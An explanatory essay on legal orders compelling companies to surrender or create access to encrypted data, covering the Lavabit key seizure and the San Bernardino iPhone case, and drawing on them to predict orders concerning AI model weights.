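# Legal orders to preserve or surrender access: Lavabit, Apple v. FBI, UK technical capability notices, and what they predict for AI model weights

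## What kinds of order can a government give a company that holds locked data?

Governments investigating crimes or gathering intelligence often want data that a company holds in encrypted form. If the company refuses to help, or cannot read the data itself, they can try to compel it. How far that power goes is disputed in several countries, and three cases show much of the range of possible orders. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, a small email provider, to hand over the private keys that protected its service. In 2016 another US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get past the lock on an attacker's iPhone. In 2025, according to press reports that the British government will neither confirm nor deny, the UK ordered Apple to ensure it could open iCloud data that customers had encrypted so that not even Apple could read it.

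Companies that build artificial intelligence may face the same kind of demand. Their most valuable possession is a large file of numbers, the model weights, and a developer could lock that file so that opening it requires someone else's cooperation. Whether the lock would still protect the file after a government order depends on what the order demands.

### Who can read an email

Encryption is a mathematical process that makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key, according to *What Should I Know About Encryption?*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group. The key is just a string of characters, according to Cloudflare's *What is email encryption?*, so people can copy it, store it in several places, or seize it.

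Suppose Maria, who uses Gmail, emails Tom, who uses Apple's iCloud Mail. The message first travels from her laptop in a café to Google. Her browser and Google's server encrypt everything that passes between them, so whoever runs the café's Wi-Fi can't read it. The protected connection ends at Google's server, which decrypts the message. Google's server then sends it to Apple's over a connection protected by TLS (Transport Layer Security), if both servers support it. Google's *Email Encryption FAQs* likens this protection to a temporary envelope, and email without it to a postcard. Each server has its own private key, the TLS key, which it uses to prove its identity and protect its connections. Protecting the connections in this way is called encryption in transit. It keeps out eavesdroppers on the network, but Google and Apple can both read what Maria wrote.

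Apple also encrypts the message when storing it on disk. This encryption "at rest" protects the message if a thief takes the disk, but Apple can still read it because Apple has the key. According to Apple's *iCloud data security overview*, Apple holds the key for mail whichever setting Tom chooses, because iCloud Mail has to work with other email systems. Tom's iPhone may hold another copy of Maria's message, locked behind his passcode, which Apple cannot read. Apple's *Legal Process Guidelines* (2025) tell US police that the company cannot extract data from a locked device running iOS 8 or later, because it does not have the key.

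Maria can keep both companies from reading her message by scrambling it on her laptop before she sends it, so that only Tom's key can unscramble it. In this method, called end-to-end encryption, the keys exist only on the users' devices. Google acknowledges that when a Gmail user receives a message encrypted with PGP, one such tool, Gmail cannot even index the words for search. PGP does not encrypt the addresses, so the companies still know that Maria wrote to Tom.

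In a related arrangement, an employer holds the keys. Google's *Send Gmail end-to-end encrypted emails to anyone* (2025) announced that Workspace customers who use its client-side encryption could send encrypted email to people at any provider. The customer controls the keys, and Google says its servers have no access to them. A government that wanted those messages would probably have to direct its order to the customer instead of Google.

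Apple lets users choose how most other iCloud data is protected. By default, 15 categories have end-to-end encryption, including health data and saved passwords. Turning on the optional Advanced Data Protection setting raises the number to 25, adding backups, photos and notes. Apple then can't help recover the data if a user loses access to the account and has no passcode, recovery contact or recovery key.

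A company that cannot read its users' data today may be one changed setting or software update away from reading it, because it wrote the software that moves the encryption keys. By default, when a user backs up a phone to iCloud, the backup includes a copy of the key to their stored messages, and Apple can open the backup. If a user turns off Advanced Data Protection, the phone uploads its keys to Apple's servers. If a user leaves it on but chooses to view files in a web browser, Apple gets temporary access to the keys. Much of the legal argument concerns whether a government can make a company change its settings or software to gain access.

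### Warrants, subpoenas, gags and contempt

US authorities need different legal orders for different parts of Maria's email. A subpoena is a command to testify or to produce documents and other items, and it typically involves no judge, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. A warrant is a judge's order that authorizes a search, issued after investigators show probable cause to believe that the place holds evidence of a crime. Google gives basic registration details and some internet addresses in response to a subpoena. It requires a court order in criminal cases for the sender, recipient and time of a message, and a warrant for the text.

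The 1986 statute behind these rules, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, is less strict than the companies' practice. It still lets the government subpoena messages more than 180 days old if it first notifies the customer. Apple, like Google, requires a warrant for content of any age, except in emergencies or when the customer consents.

A gag order forbids the company to reveal the demand. Without one, Apple tells customers when an agency seeks their data, unless it sees a risk to someone's safety. A gag can also accompany a National Security Letter, a US demand for limited subscriber information that needs no judge's approval. If that gag has no end date, Apple asks for a court to review it, and the government then has 30 days to justify it. British law bars Apple from commenting on the notice at all. This secrecy is the main reason public knowledge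 of the UK case relies so heavily on leaks and short summaries from the tribunal.

Civil contempt is a penalty, often a daily fine, that lasts until the person obeys the court's order. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tests for Distinguishing Between Civil and Criminal Contempt* distinguishes civil contempt, which is meant to bring about compliance or compensate the other side, from criminal contempt, which is meant to punish disobedience. The Department uses an old legal phrase for someone under the coercive kind of civil contempt, who holds the "keys to his own cell" because obeying ends the penalty. The phrase assumes that the person can obey, which a company that has discarded its encryption keys will want to dispute.

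### Surrender, create, preserve access, operate

A government can make four kinds of demand on a company that holds locked data, and a locksmith could receive any of them. The kind of demand is separate from the type of legal document used to make it, such as a warrant or a court order.

| Kind of order | What the company must do | The same order to a locksmith |
|---|---|---|
| Order to surrender | Hand over something it already holds, such as a key or a file | Give the police the spare key in the drawer |
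| Order to create | Build a means of access that it does not have | Make a tool for a lock that no one in the shop can open |
| Order to preserve access | Keep, or restore, its ability to open data in future | Keep a spare key for every lock sold from now on |
| Order to operate | Run its system for the government without handing it over | Keep the tools, and open doors whenever the police call |

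Orders to surrender access are routine. Every warrant for a user's stored mail is one, and Apple complies by decrypting the mail and sending a copy. The Lavabit order was far more unusual because it required the company to hand over the key itself, and a key can decrypt much more than the messages an investigator wants.

An order to create asks for work, and for a product that did not exist before. The iPhone order was of this kind. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *From Clipper Chips to Claude*, a law firm's history of such disputes, point out that the FBI dropped the case before any court had settled whether the government may force a company to alter the security of its own product. Australia's parliament has written the distinction into law. The Australian Department of Home Affairs describes one type of notice that obliges a provider to help within its existing business functions, and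 another that obliges it to build a new capability. The second needs the approval of two ministers, the Attorney-General and the Minister for Communications. (Australians call it a technical capability notice. The UK uses the same name for a different instrument.)

Orders to operate get less attention, perhaps because the company keeps everything it had. If police bring a warrant that meets California's privacy statute, Apple may extract data from old iPhones running iOS 4 to iOS 7 and give it to them while keeping its method. Apple says that, apart from that statute, it has found no established legal authority that requires it to do such work for investigators. National security law goes further, since orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can compel Google to assist with electronic surveillance as well as disclose stored data.

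An order to preserve access governs what a company may build, rather than demanding data it already holds, so that a later warrant will find something readable. The Clinton administration tried to do this across a whole industry in 1993 with the Clipper Chip, an encryption module for telecommunications equipment that would have given federal agencies access through keys held in escrow. Officials argued that criminals and foreign adversaries would otherwise hide behind unbreakable encryption. Opponents replied that anyone who discovered an access point built for the police could use it. Lee and colleagues recount that the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found a basic flaw in the escrow mechanism in 1994, and that the plan was effectively dead by 1996. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* makes the same objection to the reported notice to Apple, which the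 group understands as an attempt to secure future access to users' data. The group also concedes that no public document shows what the notice requires.

An order can belong to more than one kind. If a company no longer holds its keys, an order to restore access is usually also an order to create, because the company has to build something to comply.

### Preserving records is a different thing

US law has a long-standing duty to "preserve" records, which is easy to confuse with an order to preserve access. Under the U.S. Code, a provider that receives a government request must keep the records and other evidence in its possession for 90 days, and for another 90 if the government asks again. This prevents evidence from being lost while investigators apply for a warrant. *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve* explains that the request needs no court order and does not apply to future records. Apple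 complies by making a single copy of the customer data that exists at the time.

Such a request does not change who holds the key. If Tom has turned on Advanced Data Protection, Apple cannot read the copy of his photos that it sets aside any more than it can read the original. An order to preserve access would stop Apple from offering Tom that setting, or make Apple weaken it. The distinction will matter for AI companies too, because a court order to keep chat logs does not require a developer to keep a key to its model.

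### Model weights and who holds them

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model to produce answers, which is called inference, or alter it, including by training it to stop refusing requests.

The weights are a file, so a developer can encrypt them as Apple encrypts Tom's photos. Weight custody is the arrangement of keys, hardware and people that determines who can decrypt, copy or use the weights. In the simplest arrangement, a few senior engineers can do all three. In a stricter one, the developer might divide the key among several people or organizations so that none of them, nor the developer itself, could extract a readable copy alone.

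The comparison with email has two limits. First, Apple can store Tom's photos for years without seeing them, whereas an AI developer earns its money by using the weights, and its computers must process them every time a customer asks a question. Second, the government wanted Apple's help to read what someone had written or stored, but it may want an AI developer to let it use the model or to change how the model behaves. Lee and colleagues see this as the new element in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over safeguards on military use. In their view, tampering with an AI system affects the decisions it makes, whereas a phone that has been tampered with reveals what a person said.

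A developer that locks itself out of its own weights seems best protected against an order to surrender them, because it has no readable copy to give. The other three orders are harder to defeat. The engineers who designed the lock may be able to design a way around it, a government may forbid the lock before anyone installs it, and a developer that serves the model to paying customers can also serve it to a government ministry.

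## Why did Lavabit have to hand over its encryption keys in 2013?

Ladar Levison owned and ran Lavabit, a Dallas email service for customers who wanted more privacy than Gmail or Yahoo offered. In the summer of 2013, the FBI was investigating one of those customers. The court papers keep the customer's name secret, but The Intercept's *Encrypted Email Service Once Used by Edward Snowden to Relaunch* (2017) identifies him as Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents from the National Security Agency. By early August, a federal judge was fining Levison $5,000 a day for refusing to surrender Lavabit's TLS encryption keys.

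The case has a reputation for establishing that US courts can make a company give up its keys. The appeal decided something much narrower.

### Two layers of encryption and five pairs of keys

Judge G. Steven Agee described two layers of encryption in *In re* (2014), the opinion that decided Lavabit's appeal. Storage encryption protected mail on Lavabit's servers so that, in theory, only the customer could open it. Transport encryption protected everything sent between customer and server, including passwords. For this layer Lavabit used TLS, which the court papers call by its older name, SSL.

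Lavabit's selling point in 2013 was that it encrypted stored mail, which few email providers did. It advertised that even its own administrators could not read customers' mail. The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike explained in *A critique of Lavabit* why this was an overstatement. When a new customer chose a passphrase and sent it to the server, the server made a pair of keys, locked the private one with the passphrase, and stored it. The server encrypted incoming mail with the customer's public key. To read a message, the customer sent the passphrase again, and the server unlocked the private key, decrypted the message and sent it back in readable form. Lavabit could have looked at the passphrase or the message at that point, so customers had to rely on its promise not to.

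With this design, anyone who could read a customer's connection could capture the password and use it to open the stored mail. Lavabit warned in its opening brief on appeal, *In re* (2013), that the TLS keys would expose passwords as well as messages.

Lavabit had only five pairs of TLS keys, one for each mail protocol it supported (a method by which a mail program communicates with a server). Every customer who used a given protocol relied on the same pair, so no key belonged to the FBI's target alone. Agee attributed this sharing to technical and financial reasons and noted that some other email providers also shared keys among customers. Prosecutors explained in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief of the United States* (2013) that they needed all the keys even for one account, because one customer might use any of the protocols. Demanding the keys to investigate one person therefore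 exposed more than 400,000 customers.

### What someone with the private key can do

A person who obtains a server's private key can read connections as they happen and impersonate the server. Agee added that in some circumstances that person can also decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

A server's private key could expose whole sessions because of how connections began. In the method common in 2013, the customer's computer picked a secret number, encrypted it with the server's public key, and sent it. The server decrypted it with the private key, and both sides used the number to calculate temporary keys for the rest of the session. An eavesdropper with a copy of the private key could decrypt the number, calculate the same temporary keys, and read everything that followed, even in a recording made two years earlier. Netcraft's *SSL*, an article by an internet security company, pointed out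 that a government might store encrypted traffic for this reason, since one key, perhaps obtained by court order, could later decrypt all the stored traffic from a busy site.

Forward secrecy defends against this. The two sides create a fresh secret for each connection and discard it afterwards, and the server uses its long-term private key only to prove its identity. When Google (2011) turned the feature on for Gmail, it said that not even the server's operator would be able to decrypt past sessions. Someone with the private key can still impersonate the server, but only while the communication is taking place (Ristic, 2013). To do so, an eavesdropper has to get into the middle of a live connection, which is harder than copying traffic and sorting through it later.

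Most major sites lacked forward secrecy when Google adopted it. According to Marlinspike, Lavabit's servers did not prioritize it, so the government could have used the keys to decrypt any Lavabit traffic it had already collected. He speculated that the government might really have wanted old emails. Prosecutors told the court that they would look at and keep only what their order covered.

### From the first order to the shutdown

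In June, Lavabit gave the FBI the target's billing and subscriber details in response to a subpoena. The dispute began on June 28, when a magistrate judge issued a pen/trap order. Such orders allow investigators to record in real time who communicates with whom, but not what they say. The order ran for 60 days and covered information such as email addresses, login times and the internet addresses from which the customer connected. It also required Lavabit to provide whatever information and technical help the FBI needed to install and use its recording device.

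FBI agents visited Levison the same day. According to Agee, he told them the customer had turned on Lavabit's encryption. He also led them to believe that he could get around it but would not, because he didn't want to defeat his own system. The magistrate judge responded within hours with a second order, which required Lavabit to supply the data unencrypted and warned of criminal contempt.

For the next eleven days Levison ignored the FBI's requests to talk. On July 9 the district court ordered him to appear and explain himself. Two days later prosecutors issued a grand jury subpoena that also demanded the keys. According to the Department of Justice, when agents knocked on his door to deliver it, they saw him leave by the back and drive away. They served him that evening, and prosecutors later withdrew the subpoena.

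On July 13 Levison offered to collect the target's login times, internet addresses and message headers himself, using software he would write, for $2,000. He would deliver the data at the end of the 60 days, or occasionally sooner if his schedule allowed. Daily delivery would cost another $1,500. Prosecutors refused because they wanted the data in real time and would have had no way to check what he gave them.

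Under this plan, the government would have ordered Lavabit to carry out the surveillance itself instead of surrendering its keys. The Department of Justice said agents are usually happy to let a provider carry out a pen/trap order with its own equipment, and that Lavabit had this option from the first day. But Lavabit's owner, who had been avoiding the FBI, made the offer fifteen days late and promised to deliver the data at his own convenience. A prompt offer of daily data might well have kept the keys out of the case.

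On July 16 Judge Claude Hilton of the district court issued a seizure warrant under the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law on access to stored email. It covered everything needed to decrypt the target's communications, "including encryption keys and SSL keys." Levison appeared before Hilton that day without a lawyer and agreed to let the FBI install its device, but he objected to handing over the keys because that would compromise all the secure traffic on his network. Hilton doubted that his pen/trap order covered the keys, but saw no need to decide because he had just issued a warrant for them. The prosecutor agreed, and said the government had asked for the warrant "to avoid litigating this issue."

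The FBI then installed the device. It captured a stream of encrypted data and could not tell which parts belonged to the target.

Levison hired a lawyer again, and on July 25 Lavabit asked the court to cancel the warrant and the subpoena, but did not challenge the pen/trap order. Hilton rejected the request on August 1, called the warrant narrow and specific, and gave Lavabit until 5 p.m. the next day to produce the keys. Shortly before the deadline, Levison gave the FBI an 11-page printout that he said contained the keys, in 4-point type that was mostly illegible. Prosecutors asked for an ordinary electronic file by the morning of August 5. Lavabit did not provide one, and Hilton imposed the daily fine on both Levison and the company for civil contempt.

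On August 7 Levison left a disk containing the keys at the FBI's Dallas office. He shut Lavabit down the same day, and his customers lost access to their accounts. By then the government had missed nearly six weeks of data on its target.

A gag order prevented Levison from telling customers what had happened to the keys. He wrote on his website only that he refused to become complicit in crimes against the American people. When the surrender became public that autumn, GoDaddy revoked the certificates it had issued to vouch for Lavabit's keys. Dark Reading's *GoDaddy Cancels Lavabit's Crypto Key* quoted a spokeswoman as saying that industry policy required this once an outsider had a private key. If Lavabit had stayed open, the keys would therefore have been useful to the FBI only while nobody knew it had them.

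### Did the law cover keys?

Lavabit appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four nearby states. Lavabit and the government argued over two statutes and the Constitution.

The pen/trap statute has two clauses on a provider's duty to help. For a pen register, which records outgoing addresses, the provider must give all assistance "necessary to accomplish the installation" of the device. For a trap-and-trace device, which records incoming addresses, the duty extends to assistance "including installation and operation." Under both clauses, the work should be unobtrusive and interfere as little as possible with the service.

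Lavabit read these words as a duty to help the FBI attach its equipment without alerting the target, for example by pointing out the right cable. It argued that they did not oblige a company to make the surveillance succeed, and that Congress would not have hidden a power to seize the keys to an entire email service in a minor clause about installation.

The Department of Justice answered that the statute defines a pen register as a device that "records or decodes" addressing information, so a device that can't decode the addresses isn't yet a pen register. It argued that Lavabit's reading would let a landlord tell the police where the telephone wire was and then refuse to unlock the door. Lavabit's *Reply Brief of Appellants* (2013) lists the places where prosecutors had written that the FBI "installed" the device before it had the keys.

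Lavabit had a good point about installation, but the word "operation" is harder for it to explain away, because the FBI's device was both a pen register and a trap-and-trace device. Lavabit argued that the clause required only that the device operate unobtrusively, even if it produced nothing useful. This seems a strained reading of a law meant to make surveillance orders work.

Lavabit also relied on another law, which requires telephone companies to build networks that the police can tap but exempts email providers. The ACLU (2013), a civil liberties group that supported Lavabit's appeal, argued that this exemption had left Lavabit free to put security first. The Department accepted that Lavabit could design its system as it pleased, but said that a company that had chosen not to build its own means of carrying out a pen/trap order could not refuse to help the government carry one out.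 Lavabit's lawyer had estimated that the necessary code would take 20 to 40 hours to write.

The Stored Communications Act gave the government a weaker case. A warrant under that law can reach the contents of communications or information "pertaining to a subscriber," and the keys were not contents. The Department of Justice argued that information can pertain to a subscriber even if the subscriber doesn't know it, as with an internet address, or if it also concerns other people, as with telephone records. Lavabit replied that a record of Hal calling Mario is information about both of them, whereas a server's private key reveals nothing about either. Lavabit's reading is more natural, because if a key shared by 400,000 people pertains to each of them, then almost anything a provider holds would pertain to its subscribers.

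The parties also disagreed about the burden on the company. Lavabit said the order forced it either to close or to keep charging customers for security it could no longer provide. The Department replied that Lavabit's privacy policy had warned customers that it would obey legal demands, and that Levison himself had proposed replacing the keys once the surveillance ended. Prosecutors had agreed to this and estimated the cost at perhaps $100. Lavabit answered that its policy referred to disclosing information about an individual user, and that even 60 days of secret access to everyone's mail, which the government could ask to renew, was unacceptable. The ACLU cited a 1977 Supreme Court decision, central to the later iPhone case, that bars courts from imposing unreasonable burdens on third parties who help investigators.

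### The hotel and the master key

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. It requires a warrant to be based on probable cause and to describe specifically what officers may search and seize. Lavabit argued that the warrant met neither requirement.

Lavabit argued that a warrant must seek the proceeds, tools or evidence of a crime, and that its TLS keys were none of these. It said the keys were the lawful secret of an innocent business, like the formula for Coca-Cola. The Department of Justice cited a 1967 Supreme Court decision that refers to evidence that will "aid in a particular apprehension or conviction," and argued that a key qualifies if it helps to catch a suspect. The Department added that judges routinely let officers copy encryption keys. Lavabit replied that the keys in the cases the Department cited had belonged to the suspects.

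Lavabit also objected that the government had grounds to suspect only one customer but was demanding the means to read every customer's messages. It compared this to demanding the master key to a hotel in order to search one guest's room. The Department replied that Lavabit had no separate key for each customer, and that it could not defeat a warrant by choosing to use one key for everybody. The Department added that the FBI's device would automatically discard other customers' data before any person saw it, and that an agent who went further would be committing a crime. Lavabit answered that the government had produced no evidence of how the device worked. It also argued that intercepting hundreds of thousands of people's messages is a search even if only a computer examines them, and only for a moment.

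The Justice Department's position on this question depended heavily on trusting agents to follow the court's orders. The keys could decrypt more than those orders allowed agents to read, and Levison could not check how anyone used the keys after he handed over the disk.

### What the appeal decided

On April 16, 2014, a three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit unanimously upheld the contempt finding for reasons that had little to do with encryption. The ruling left all of these issues unsettled.

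US appeals courts do not normally consider an argument that a party forfeited by failing to make it in the trial court. Lavabit had asked Hilton to cancel the warrant and the subpoena, but its only recorded objection to giving up the keys under the pen/trap order was one sentence Levison spoke on July 16. Agee called it a "vague statement of personal preference." In it, Levison did not question whether the statute gave the court power to demand keys, which was Lavabit's main argument on appeal. At the August 1 hearing, Lavabit had also conceded that the government was entitled to the information it wanted.

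An appeals court can sometimes consider a forfeited argument if the trial judge's error was plain, meaning obvious under existing law. The Fourth Circuit requires more than that in civil cases. Lavabit's lawyers never argued that Hilton's error met either standard, so Agee held that they had abandoned this ground for review as well.

They offered the excuses that Levison had appeared without a lawyer, that the question was purely one of law, and that the public cared about the answer. None persuaded the court. Agee observed that a company like Lavabit probably should not have been allowed to appear without a lawyer, and that the question's great public importance was, if anything, a reason to wait for a case with a fuller record.

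Lavabit's best excuse was that the prosecutor had told Hilton the warrant would avoid litigation over the pen/trap order, so the company argued that it was unfair to blame it for then concentrating on the warrant. Agee replied that the government had never stopped relying on the pen/trap order, and that the August 1 order cited both documents as its basis. This is a harsh result for a man who had appeared in court without a lawyer and heard Hilton himself doubt that the pen/trap order covered keys. But Lavabit had a lawyer by August 1, and that day's written order should have alerted him that the pen/trap order still mattered.

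Lavabit had challenged the warrant in the trial court, but the appeals court declined to rule on it. Hilton's demand for the keys had rested on two independent grounds, the pen/trap order and the warrant, and either one, if valid, was enough to sustain the finding of contempt. Since Lavabit had lost its chance to attack the pen/trap order, the court didn't need to examine the warrant. Agee added that some of the arguments about the warrant were constitutional, and federal courts avoid constitutional questions they don't have to answer. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, had noticed when the government filed its brief that the court might not reach the warrant, and remarked that the government would win on the procedural point alone.

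### Did the case create a power to compel keys?

The Fourth Circuit upheld the contempt finding against Lavabit without deciding whether the pen/trap statute or the Stored Communications Act reaches encryption keys, or whether the Fourth Amendment permits their seizure. It is therefore wrong to say that the case established a government power to compel disclosure of keys. The ruling binds later courts on how a party must preserve an argument for appeal. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit*, a legal analysis published on the day of the decision, called the government's power to compel key disclosure an open question. EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Lavabit, reads the outcome the same way. Both sympathized with the company, but the text of the opinion supports their reading.

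The claim is more accurate as a description of what happened to Levison. A trial judge ordered Lavabit to surrender its keys and fined it when it refused, and the FBI had them 40 days after the first order. The appeals court left the penalty in place. One trial judge's order does not bind other courts, but prosecutors can cite it as an example. A small company facing a daily fine may also not be able to wait for an appeal.

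No later US decision appears to have settled the point. EFF's page on the case mentions none. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*, updated in August 2026, ends in June 2016, when Hilton lifted the remaining gag orders on Levison. Judges often seal surveillance orders, so a trial court could have ruled on the question in secret. The ACLU reported in 2013 that Microsoft, Google and Facebook said they had never given the government their TLS keys and would vigorously challenge an order to hand them over.

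### A key that nobody can copy

Levison responded to the case with a technical safeguard. When he relaunched Lavabit in January 2017, he told The Intercept that the TLS key had been "our biggest threat." The company now kept its key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. Lavabit's staff generated a long passphrase without seeing it, used it to protect the key, loaded the key into the device, and destroyed the passphrase. One of the developers said that they could not get the key back out and that the device would erase it if anyone tried.

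*A Court Order is an Insider Attack*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, defended this kind of design during the original dispute. A company's computers can't distinguish an employee who copies data for a court from one who copies it for a drug cartel, so any safeguard that stops the second will also stop the first. The post argued that with such a safeguard in 2013, Lavabit could not have complied with the order for its keys. Whether a judge would have accepted that as an excuse is a separate legal question.

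A court could still reach a customer's mail without taking the key out of the module. The module has to use the key each time someone connects, and the server behind it still receives what the customer sends. In the simplest of the three modes that Lavabit planned for its new service, the company's server would still encrypt the mail itself, much as before. A court could order Lavabit to record one customer's connections, which is roughly what Levison had offered to do for $2,000.

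## Could a court make Apple write software to unlock the San Bernardino iPhone?

Lavabit already had the keys that the FBI demanded, but in 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to create a new version of the iPhone's operating system that would let agents guess a passcode as many times as they liked. A judge ordered Apple to write it, and Apple objected. The case ended six weeks after the order without a ruling on whether the judge had the power to issue it.

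On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died later that day in a shoot-out with police. FBI agents with a warrant searched a car outside Farook's home and found an iPhone 5c. It belonged to his employer, the county health department, which agreed to a search of the phone. The FBI obtained the phone's iCloud backups, but the latest was from October 19, and agents thought anything newer might exist only on the phone.

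On February 16, 2016, prosecutors asked the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California to make Apple help unlock the iPhone. Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* the same day, before hearing from Apple, and gave the company five business days to object. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, responded with an open letter to customers, calling the unlocking software "too dangerous to create."

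### Ten wrong guesses

An iPhone encrypts its user's data. According to Apple's iOS security guide, the phone calculates the key from the passcode and a secret number built into its processor. The FBI had to guess the passcode on Farook's own phone, because a copy of the data on a faster computer would have lacked that number.

A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, so Apple added two software obstacles to guessing. After several wrong guesses, the phone makes the person wait before trying again. If the user has turned on an optional setting, the phone also destroys the key needed to read its data after ten wrong guesses. The FBI did not know whether Farook had turned it on. If he had, ten random guesses would have had a one in a thousand chance of finding the code, and failure would have made the evidence on the phone unreadable.

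Pym ordered Apple to bypass or disable the erase function and to let the FBI submit passcodes by cable or wireless connection instead of typing them on the screen. Apple also had to remove any delay between guesses beyond what the hardware needed.

Apple's security guide gave that time as about 80 milliseconds per guess. At that speed a computer could try every four-digit code in 800 seconds and every six-digit code in 80,000 seconds. The table compares this with two slower methods, one assuming five seconds to type each code by hand and the other assuming a one-hour wait after each guess.

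| Passcode | Possible codes | By computer, 80 milliseconds each | By hand, 5 seconds each | With a one-hour wait each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 10,000 | 13 minutes | 14 hours | 14 months |
| Six digits | 1,000,000 | 22 hours | 58 days | 114 years |

These are the times needed to try every code. On average, the right one would turn up halfway through. The court papers describe Farook's passcode only as numeric. If he had chosen six characters from the lowercase letters and digits, the same computer would have needed up to five and a half years. Apple's software would have removed the features that made a short passcode safe, without changing the encryption.

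### Why the FBI could not write the software itself

An iPhone runs only software that Apple has signed. Apple signs a program by using a private key to calculate a signature that nobody could produce without the key. The phone checks this signature before it loads an operating system and rejects anything that fails. Prosecutors argued in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016) that only Apple could help, because it controlled the signature and restricted access to the source code, the human-readable version of the software that engineers would need to modify.

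Pym's order allowed for a fairly contained operation. The new software would run in the phone's temporary memory and leave the installed system and Farook's data unchanged. Apple would write the phone's unique identifier into the software so that it would run only on that phone. The company could keep the phone on its own premises while the FBI submitted passcode guesses remotely. Apple could also propose another method and tell the government what the work would cost.

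Apple could no longer read a locked phone, but it could still change the software that protected the data. An AI developer that can retrain its model has a similar power. Apple's public statements had not clearly distinguished between reading the data and changing the software. In 2014 Apple told customers on its website that "it's not technically feasible for us to respond to government warrants" for data on phones running iOS 8. Prosecutors pointed out that Apple later changed the wording to say it "will not perform" such extractions.

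The government could also try to seize the signing key. Apple (2016) complained in its final brief that prosecutors had implicitly threatened to demand the key and the source code if the company would not write the software itself. Prosecutors also cited the Lavabit appeal on the page where they raised this. Such a demand would have required Apple to surrender something it already had instead of creating something new. The consequences would have been far wider, because the software Pym described would open one phone, whereas someone with Apple's source code and signing key could make software for any iPhone. Apple called the security implications catastrophic.

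### The gambling ring and the telephone company

Pym issued her order under the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other lawful orders. She had approved a warrant to search the phone, and prosecutors argued that it would be worthless without Apple's help.

The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The FBI was investigating an illegal gambling operation and wanted the telephone company to help it install a pen register. Congress had not yet passed a statute on pen registers. The Supreme Court upheld an order that required the company to help, and considered three factors:

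- how far removed the company was from the "underlying controversy";
- whether the order placed an unreasonable burden on it;
- whether the government needed its help.

Apple and the government agreed that these factors mattered, but Apple argued that the court should not even consider them. The Act authorizes only orders "agreeable to the usages and principles of law," and Apple said this meant the kinds of order courts could traditionally issue. Apple knew of no order that had forced an uninvolved company to create software for the police. Prosecutors answered that the Supreme Court had rejected such a static reading in 1948, when it said law "expands and develops as new problems arise."

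Apple also warned that the government's theory set no limit on what courts could demand. If a court could order whatever a search required, Apple argued, it could make the company write software to track a phone's location or listen through its microphone. Prosecutors replied that a court can use the Act only to support its existing authority, in this case a valid warrant, and that the three factors protect companies from arbitrary demands.

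### Was Apple too far removed?

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), prosecutors argued that Apple remained closely involved with its phones long after selling them. It licensed the software, approved every app and sent signed updates. Its servers had received a backup from Farook's phone as recently as October. Prosecutors wrote that Apple had established "suzerainty over its users' phones" and could not now claim to be uninvolved.

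Prosecutors also blamed Apple for the obstacle. The telephone company in 1977 had not arranged its lines to keep investigators out, whereas Apple had designed a phone that kept them out even when they had a warrant and, prosecutors said, had advertised this to sell more phones. In their view, a company that creates such a barrier has little reason to complain when a court orders its removal.

Apple replied that it neither owned nor possessed the phone, and that the crime was over. The gamblers, by contrast, had still been using the telephone company's lines when the FBI asked for help. Apple said that if a software license connected it closely enough to the phone, every manufacturer would remain tied to every product it sold. It also denied designing its security against the police, and said that none of its 627 American advertisements since October 2014 had promoted the ability to block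 law enforcement.

The advertising count does not rebut the web page that prosecutors quoted. But the prosecutors' argument about design oddly implies that the better a company protects its customers from thieves, the more responsible it becomes for helping the police get in. No statute barred Apple from building the lock, and the Department had conceded that Lavabit was also free to design its own system, though not to refuse lawful orders. The signing key is better evidence that Apple was not a stranger to the case, because the company still decided what software Farook's phone would run.

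### A few weeks' work

Apple estimated that the software would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. According to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016), the work would take a "substantial portion of their time" and include documentation and extensive testing as well as new code. Even if the engineers did nothing else, that would total 12 to 40 weeks of one person's labor. Prosecutors noted that Apple had more than 100,000 employees and that the government was willing to pay.

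Apple objected mainly to the kind of work the order required. It said no court had ever used the All Writs Act to make a company write new software that weakened its own security. Prosecutors cited *Mountain Bell*, a 1980 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bound Pym. In that case, a court had made a telephone company program twelve computers to trace incoming calls, although the company complained about the demands on its staff and equipment. Apple answered that a technician had typed instructions into a system that could already trace calls, and that the telephone company itself used this feature. The Ninth Circuit had also called its holding narrow.

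*Mountain Bell* helps the government more than Apple admitted, since it shows that a court can order technical work that a company finds disruptive. But ordering that work is far from ordering a company to design a tool. Prosecutors could only suggest that the tracing programs in a similar Pennsylvania case, which took a minute to enter, must have taken longer to develop. The telephone company had presumably developed them for its own purposes.

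The larger dispute was over what counts as a burden. The government counted only the direct burden of obeying this order, and treated harm to Apple's reputation or to other people's security as speculation. Apple wanted Pym to consider what would happen afterwards. FBI Director James Comey had told Congress that he would "of course" return to the courts to ask for help with other devices, and a local prosecutor spoke of thousands of phones. According to AFP's *Apple's legal arguments in iPhone encryption* (2016), Apple expected to need full-time staff in a new "hacking" department.

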